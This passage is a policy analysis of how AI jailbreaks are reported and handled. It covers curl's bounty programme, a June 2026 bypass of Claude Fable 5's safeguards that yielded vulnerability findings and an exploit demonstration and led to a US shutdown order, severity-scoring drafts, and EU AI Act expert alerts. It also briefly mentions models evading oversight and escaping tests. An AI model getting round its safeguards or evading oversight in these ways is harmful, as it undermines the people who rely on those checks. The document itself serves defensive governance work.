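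Some flaws may be impossible to fix completely. Google says in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks may not be feasible. The AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave are optimistic about individual fixes because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

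These views are compatible, since a developer can stop one jailbreak quickly while others remain undiscovered. A fixed deadline would therefore work better for stopping the reported jailbreak than for making the model resistant to jailbreaks in general. A developer could stop the reported jailbreak by the deadline and show that it had done so, but nobody currently knows how to guarantee general resistance.

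AI models are easier to fix than ordinary software in one respect. If people use a model through the developer's service, the developer can change it for everybody at once, without waiting for phone manufacturers or users to install an update.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. Users can also train their copies further, and *Policy Pulse* points out that disclosure programmes now have to consider altered copies that no developer controls.

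Outdated copies of curl also stay in use for years, but their owners generally want to replace them once they learn of a flaw. Someone who keeps an old model because it will help with an attack does not want to replace it. Publishing a jailbreak for that model would make it more dangerous for as long as copies exist, so the usual promise to publish after 90 days may do more harm than good. A reporter could instead publish the type of danger and the affected versions, and keep the method private.

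### Too many reports

AI developers are adopting reward programmes while software projects are struggling to run them. The curl project began its programme in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For several years, more than 15% of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people used AI to produce long, plausible reports of nonexistent flaws, each of which the security team still had to check.

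The project tried several remedies. Stenberg added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He rejected charging a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

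curl ended its rewards on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The number of reports fell substantially, although the change of site makes it hard to know how much of the fall came from removing the money. The team found that GitHub's system could not publish rejected reports, label them or keep its internal notes private. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

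The problem changed around then. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and the reports were better than ever. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Many other reports accurately described ordinary bugs that posed no security risk. Stenberg (2026) put the share of such bugs at about 43% earlier in the year. In one batch of 45 findings, 36 were ordinary bugs and about five were vulnerabilities.

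Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on these reports, and his wife became concerned about his hours. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They returned rested, and no emergency had forced them to reopen early, but Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause. Other security teams he belonged to kept accepting reports and saw little reduction in their number.

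The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. It had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% to people who found flaws and 20% to support fixes, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne attributed the pause to AI upsetting the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) adds that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March.

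According to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose sharply, while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects with rewards, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Node's reward programme later stopped too, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

GitHub kept its own bounty but raised its standards. It welcomes the use of AI if a person checks the result and submits a working demonstration of the harm. Reporting something on GitHub's published list of exclusions can lower a researcher's reputation score on HackerOne. GitHub now rewards small improvements with branded merchandise instead of cash. Node also set a minimum reputation score for reporters before its programme closed.

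An AI developer could not copy all of these rules. Requiring a working demonstration is sensible for a website flaw, but a demonstration of a jailbreak related to chemical weapons might consist of the instructions that the safeguard is meant to block. The developer would have to accept redacted evidence and run its own test of the method. A minimum reputation score would exclude poor reports, but it would also exclude a newcomer who had found a serious flaw.

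Accreditation could help a developer sort reports, but the developer would still need enough staff to handle them. curl's hardest months came after its reports had improved, when the team could no longer dismiss most of them. Large AI developers have far more money than curl and can hire more people. They would need to, because a company whose model might help someone build a weapon could not safely stop accepting reports for a month.

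## The June 2026 report about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a weakness in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the highest levels of the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found the weakness, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials. About a day later, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. No procedure existed for handling such a report, so the people involved improvised one.

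### From release to return

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Amazon was among the first 12 to get it, through a programme called Glasswing, which was meant to let partners repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners, but has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

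Those safeguards include filters called classifiers, which Anthropic set to also block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, but the company suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and for longer tasks within days. Someone was therefore likely to find another bypass soon after the release.

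Within about two days, Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Kahn (2026), who covered the dispute for Fortune, wrote that it was unclear exactly when Amazon did so and why it was testing the model.

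This would have been an ordinary coordinated disclosure if Amazon had told nobody else, but on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that other companies' advanced models worried him too. Herrera and Nolan attribute the account of the first call to two people familiar with Amazon, which has good reason to present Jassy's mention of the finding as incidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

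On Friday 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or take its models down. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

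Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter to the company, Lutnick cited "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an improved classifier.

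### Two accounts of 12 June

Nobody disputes what the letter required or that Anthropic complied, but the two sides describe the hours before it very differently. The table draws on Anthropic's statements, the CNAS paper, and what unnamed people on both sides told Axios for its article of 13 June and for *They screwed us* (2026), published on 15 June.

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
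|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and went ahead | The government knew the date and gave explicit approval |
| The finding | A jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner" | A narrow bypass that gave access to nothing special |
| Friday's talks | Officials spent hours trying to get the model withdrawn | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes |
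| The evidence | Amazon's report showed a threat to national security | The government described its evidence only verbally |
| The response | The company would not act | The company never refused to resolve the issue |

The reported timings are easier to reconcile than the rest of the accounts. An official told Axios that talks began early on Friday. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person close to the company says officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon. Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. He then took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. Officials said they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false".

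A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic therefore had at least four hours between the ultimatum and the order, and perhaps most of a day if the official is right about the morning. That is still very little time to design and test a new safeguard. By the 90-minute deadline, the company could only have switched the models off.

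Anthropic's complaint about missing evidence also needs some qualification. On the day of the order, it had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the government's decision, and it shared Amazon's report with an outside expert. It could examine the technical finding, but it received no written explanation of the threat in the letter or the calls and could not see why officials considered the finding an emergency.

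This may explain why one side remembers a refusal and the other does not. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue". Amodei did argue that the bypass was narrow. A company that considers a finding minor will sound uncooperative to someone who considers it an emergency. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's report that Amodei's arguments failed to persuade officials because they felt they already had "proof". The administration's side described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

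Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). But the two sides had already quarrelled over who could use the model. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Anthropic cut off one global telecoms company at the government's request. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals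 intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, although a White House official told Axios that this was unrelated. Because so much else was going on, the episode is weak evidence that a jailbreak report alone would get another developer's model taken offline. It is better evidence that a report can trigger a decision some officials already wanted.

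### How serious the finding was

Anthropic places narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous task, between minor and universal ones. It considered Amazon's finding minor because the behaviour was within the safety margin and was routine work for people who defend computer systems.

To check this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the test. But it named the models and reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, so it was taking a risk if its result was wrong.

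In its first public statement, on 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration in which the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that the model had also written code to exploit one of them. Officials who knew this from Amazon's report may have thought the company was downplaying the finding.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the update. According to Anthropic, whose safeguards were being tested, the researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is about the safeguards in general, which could still have one serious gap, so it doesn't show whether Amazon's finding was dangerous.

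The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked for help that any defender would need. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the company chose her, and she signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Kahn reported that about 100 cybersecurity professionals had signed it by 15 June. The signatories argued that other models, including freely available ones, could already do the same work.

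Moussouris also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. She was too pessimistic about a fix, since Anthropic trained a classifier that the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But she was right that the model would become less useful, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

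When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. If Anthropic's tests are right, that older model can find the same vulnerabilities. The update stopped Fable 5 from doing something its designers had meant to block, but it probably did little to hinder attackers.

Most of the evidence suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, though much of it comes from Anthropic or people who agreed with it, and officials may have had intelligence they did not share. The government could have requested the comparison with other models before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no review by other agencies had preceded the order and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Wider consultation followed the order, with the NSA, the national cyber director, the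 White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer taking part in technical discussions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source said that the government had involved far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally need.

### A report without a channel

Amazon had no agreed place to send its finding after it had told Anthropic. Jassy raised it with the White House, which referred him to the Treasury, but the Commerce Department issued the order. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* names seven officials who took part in the discussions, from cabinet secretaries to a White House policy aide. None of them worked for CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department. CAISI staff may have advised the officials, but a fixed procedure would have sent the report to CAISI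 first.

Anthropic and officials also had no shared standard for judging the severity of the bypass. Anthropic called it narrow, while officials called it a national security threat. Anthropic later acknowledged that neither governments nor developers have an agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak calls for action.

Officials improvised the deadline. Even under the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content, a host can know in advance what an order can require and only has to remove particular items, whereas Anthropic would have had to withdraw two whole models.

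Amodei argued Anthropic's case in three calls, but he had no written accusation to answer, and the people he was trying to persuade would also make the decision. Anthropic turned to an independent reviewer, Moussouris, but officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Anthropic chose her only after the dispute had begun, and a reviewer whom both sides had accepted beforehand would have been harder to reject. Lawfare criticised the company for publicly disparaging the government's evidence when its relations with the White House were already poor. The result of a safety report should not depend on how well a company handles public relations, though Lawfare's criticism may be good advice on that subject.

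The order also fitted the problem poorly. It restricted access by nationality, although a jailbreak works the same way whatever the user's nationality. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that some experts who support export controls on advanced AI found the order's breadth puzzling. One pointed out that it even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these controls on AI models unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats as an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers someone abroad. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

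Amazon was also an unusual reporter because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and develops models of its own. A shutdown would hurt Amazon as an investor and supplier but could help it as a competitor. These interests don't make the finding false, and Amazon's access and expertise made it a capable tester. But an independence rule like the one for trusted flaggers would have kept it from becoming a trusted reporter. The government trusted its "partner" without published criteria, and Amazon had no accreditation that could be suspended if the warning proved exaggerated.

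The calls from at least five other companies are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The callers may have had independent findings, which would have made the warning much stronger, or they may have been repeating what Amazon had found. The CNAS paper says that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. With written reports and reference numbers, officials could have determined within minutes whether the companies were reporting separate findings or the same one.

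The European Commission's draft guidelines recommend separating the power to send priority notices from the power to issue orders. That would not have been enough in this case. Amazon had no power to issue orders, but its notice reached people who did, and they acted on it within about a day. The process lacked an independent check between the notice and the order.

Without that check, companies may become less willing to report. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy had expected export controls, and an Amazon engineer told them that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Amazon's cloud customers also lost access to Fable 5. A company that only wants a fault repaired has reason to keep quiet if reporting it could mean losing a product it sells or depends on.

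### Scoring a jailbreak

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the June finding is helping to decide how later findings will be graded.

The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four factors and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

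- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor may raise the provisional level, for example if the developer has no quick way to limit the damage, but may never lower it. This makes it harder for a company to downplay a serious finding after scoring it.

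If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is treated as only informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

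By this logic, Amazon's finding would probably have scored CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did. Officials might not have accepted that result. Whoever chooses the tools for comparison largely determines the score, and in June that would have been Anthropic. Besides using the same scale, both sides need to agree on who does the scoring.

The draft gives a technique a score of zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a "trusted reporter" keeps it confidential. The second rule makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because attackers cannot use a technique they do not know. But a finding that a reporter keeps confidential may get a lower grade, and a slower response, than the same finding would if published. The rule also assumes that nobody else will discover the technique, although others may soon find a bypass that one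 team found within two days of a release. The draft does not explain how a reporter qualifies as trusted.

CNAS had proposed its own four factors on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them closely match Anthropic's.

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the result is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks it works for | Breadth | Universality |
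| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work an attack still takes | Ease of weaponisation | No separate factor |
| Whether it works in long, independent tasks | No separate factor | Depth |

The overlap suggests that agreeing on what to measure may be the easier part. Depth, a factor only CNAS includes, could matter more as models take on longer tasks, because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail when a model has to carry out a whole attack.

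### What Anthropic promised

Outsiders can report cyber jailbreaks through Anthropic's HackerOne programme. On 30 June, the company said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start putting preliminary protections in place immediately "upon confirmation of severity". This promise takes effect when Anthropic confirms the grade rather than when it receives the report, and it set no time limit for confirming it. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks, but a reporting channel is most useful before such harm begins.

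Anthropic also promised the government that when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. It agreed to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to take part in the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order of 2 June created.

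These promises would have closed one gap in the June episode, because officials would have heard about the jailbreak from Anthropic as well as from Amazon. But the promises are voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. Given its view of Amazon's finding, it might not have notified anyone. An outside reporter would still need a route to the government when the developer considers a problem minor and the reporter does not.

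The government lifted the controls on terms that leave much unresolved. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the crisis as over for now but says the terms need careful scrutiny. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of advanced models, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases.

The draft scale was open for comment in July. It is unclear how far Anthropic and its partners have developed it since August, or whether the monitoring team is fully in place.

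### A standing intake process

CNAS wants the government to have a permanent process for jailbreak reports, run by CAISI and the NSA. They would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry. After assessing its severity, they would share the results within the government and decide when it was safe to make the jailbreak public. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

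The response would then depend on the assessment. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only have to block the technique. More serious jailbreaks could justify changing the safeguards more widely or limiting access to people who had verified their identity. Cutting off public access would be the strongest response. The government could also help likely targets protect their systems.

Routinely testing other models is the most useful part of this proposal. In June, this testing would have shown before the order whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. CAISI would also be a more credible judge of that than Anthropic, which ran the comparison itself after its product had gone offline.

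The NSA has the expertise but is a more awkward choice, because it was reportedly already urging export controls on Anthropic before Amazon's finding, which would have given the company reason to doubt the agency's neutrality. The proposal sets no deadlines, so the power to authorise disclosure could also leave independent researchers waiting indefinitely for permission to publish. The proposal also gives the developer no right to see and answer the evidence, and it has no rules on who may report or how to treat a reporter with a commercial interest. Adding deadlines, a right of reply and rules on reporters would bring this process for testing jailbreaks closer to a trusted reporter channel.

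CNAS acknowledges that its process would only inform the government's decisions. Officials could still ignore a low severity score. It is unclear whether CAISI or the NSA has adopted any of the proposal. Some officials still see export controls as a way to influence AI companies. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that such controls could keep the companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Whenever the government contacts developers about a jailbreak, they have to consider that it might use export controls to influence them.

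## Expert alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU already has a fixed procedure for the kind of warning that Amazon's chief executive gave US officials on a call. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send reasoned warnings about general-purpose AI models, called qualified alerts, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. By early December there was no public sign that they had issued an alert.

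This is the closest existing legal procedure to an accredited channel for reports about dangerous models. But a qualified alert goes to a regulator instead of the company, and no single expert or organisation can send one without the panel's approval.

### Grounds for an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* page lists two grounds for an alert, and the panel needs "reason to suspect" that one of them applies. One ground is that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel doesn't have to prove the danger or wait for harm, so this ground can cover a hazardous capability or a failed safeguard as well as an incident. A general worry about AI would not be concrete enough, and a problem confined to one country might not count as a risk at Union level.

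The other ground is that a model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, whose developer has extra duties such as assessing and reducing risks. The law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations is to multiply six by the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) and by the word fragments in its training data. A model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments would come to about 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users. An alert on this ground could draw attention to a powerful model that is not yet being held to the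 stricter rules.

An alert must give a point of contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It should also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as evidence that members gathered themselves. Article 90 doesn't require a severity grade. It also doesn't require the model's exact version or a way to reproduce the behaviour, although the AI Office would need both to check a reported jailbreak.

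### What the Commission may do next

An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers but does not require it to. The Commission must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states are represented. It can then request documents and information from the developer, evaluate the model or require the developer to reduce the risk. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

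The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Before requesting access to the model, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation.

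A separate regulation on how developers must give access came into force on 10 August and is described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets developers see the file and respond to preliminary findings in proceedings that could end in a fine. Anthropic had fewer protections in June. The law firm CMS noted that the draft could require access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. An evaluator with that access could test the model with its filters switched off, which an outside researcher using the public version cannot do.

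The Commission can use these powers without an alert. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight. An alert mainly adds a deadline, because the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to act.

### Proposing, voting and answering

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, any member can start preparing an alert without the European Commission's permission. But the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative is not paid for it.

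More than half of all members, or 31 of the 60, must approve an alert, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members vote, 31 of them, or more than three-quarters, must agree. The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for a silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, absences would no longer count against an alert.

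The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where the panel can later correct or withdraw it. The two-week limit starts once the alert is complete. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until the panel provides it, so a vague or repeated request could delay the decision for a long time.

If the AI Office decides to use its powers, a rapporteur (the panel member leading the work) and two other panel members advise the Commission on the measures. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, but not when it closes an alert.

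### Who the experts are

The Commission invited applications for the scientific panel between June and September 2025. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one relevant area, such as testing models, cyberattacks, biological weapons or measuring the computing power used in training. Hundreds applied, according to *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025).

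The panel should also have between one and three experts from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply, and at least 48 of the 60 must come from these countries. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, blamed national governments for the quotas and doubted that every small country had a specialist in advanced AI. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 49 members from the EU and the other three countries, including at least one from every EU state, and 11 from elsewhere.

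Most panel members work in academia. The panel includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the jailbreak disclosure proposal with Barton-Cooper. Members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so an expert's employer gains no right to send alerts. The Commission can decline to renew a term when it ends, whereas trusted flagger status has no expiry date.

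During their term, panel members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban does not cover earlier jobs, but the declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) requires experts to list employment, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, including funding for their institution. Members must also declare relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. The ban concerns the expert's own contracts, so it does not clearly exclude someone whose employer tests models for developers.

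In its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for a stricter approach. It argued that AI companies had spent so heavily on academic research that the resulting conflicts of interest could only be avoided, not managed. It also warned that developers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that year. In response to this type of concern, Zenner argued that many of the best people have some industry ties, and that these are acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. His approach gives the panel more people who have tested advanced models, but it also gives developers more grounds to challenge an alert.

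### The panel's work so far

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on subjects including cyber risk and chemical and biological weapons. The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert.

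The lack of an announced alert is weak evidence that nobody has proposed one, because the regulation does not require the Commission to announce alerts. The panel was also less than six months old and meeting in person for the first time. In this first case it gave the AI Office ordinary advice, which takes less effort than an alert but does not entitle the panel to a decision within two weeks.

### Access to models and evidence

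The panel has no right of its own to test a model. Members can use a public version, but they cannot demand access to an unreleased model or to a version without safeguards. A rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the members (20 people) even to ask the AI Office to request documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.

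If the developer supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see them, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would have to come from members who had not seen them. The three readers could recommend an alert, but their duty of confidentiality may prevent them from explaining why. An alert based on a jailbreak that every member can reproduce on the public model avoids this problem.

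The AI Office may also lack the means to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

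Outsiders have no formal right to submit evidence to the panel. They can write to a member, who may use the material, but neither Article 90 nor the regulation requires anyone to acknowledge or assess it. The panel can also hold a hearing with outsiders if at least three members ask for one. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so hearings suit general questions about a type of risk, but not reports of an unfixed jailbreak or sources who need to stay anonymous.

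The regulation entitles the public to see the experts' names, their declarations, the panel's rules, and its opinions and recommendations, except where publication would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. It does not list alerts among these. The AI Office must inform the Board before it acts on an alert, but the regulation does not require it to tell the Board about an alert it closes. Panel members whose alert led to no action would have to keep any confidential evidence to themselves, so outsiders might never learn of the warning. A trusted flagger, by contrast, can record a platform's refusals in its annual report.

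### One alert, step by step

Suppose a university team finds a jailbreak that gets a widely used model to help attack the control systems of water companies in several EU countries. The regulation sets the two-week limits that end on days 22 and 69, but the other dates in this example are invented.

| Day | Step | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team sends its evidence to a panel member | The member has no duty to reply |
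| 3 | The member reproduces the jailbreak on the public model | The developer may suspend the member's account |
| 8 | A rapporteur, backed by 20 members, asks for the developer's own test results | The Commission may not have appointed a rapporteur |
| 22 | The AI Office approves the request | It may refuse, or ask for more detail |
| 36 | The developer sends the results | They may be late or incomplete |
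| 43 | The panel approves the alert with 34 votes | Most voters have not seen the results |
| 50 | The AI Office asks for more information | The two-week limit no longer applies |
| 55 | The panel answers | Unpaid members may need longer |
| 69 | The AI Office decides to evaluate the model | It may close the alert without giving reasons |

After more than two months, the AI Office has only decided to start testing, and it must still consult the Board and arrange access to the model. The panel could save time by not asking for the developer's results. If it voted on day 15 and the AI Office needed nothing more, the decision would come by day 29. But the AI Office would know less about how often the jailbreak worked and whether the developer already knew about it.

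Even 29 days is longer than the 19 days between the US order against Anthropic and the return of Fable 5 with a new classifier. The university team should therefore report the jailbreak to the developer on day 0 as well, because the alert procedure does not require anyone else to do so. An alert would be more useful if the developer ignored the team, or if the jailbreak was one of a series that showed a deeper weakness.

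If the model escaped from a test before its release, there could also be a legal dispute over whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about this.

### Is a small group of experts the right filter?

A small panel protects the AI Office from being overwhelmed by reports, as curl's security team was. The Office's 36 evaluators would struggle to investigate every claimed jailbreak, but the Office can reasonably assume that a warning approved by 31 experts deserves attention. The vote also makes it hard for one person with a grudge or a commercial interest to start an investigation. Amazon's finding, for example, would have needed the support of people with nothing to gain from a competitor's trouble.

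The same filter could easily block a warning that deserves attention. If 30 of the 60 experts believe a model could help cause a catastrophe and the other 30 are unsure, the panel cannot issue an alert, although a regulator would want to know that half its experts were alarmed. Members also have other jobs, and a specialist in biological weapons may have to persuade dozens of colleagues who work on unrelated subjects. Outsiders who find a problem before the panel does depend on a member taking an interest.

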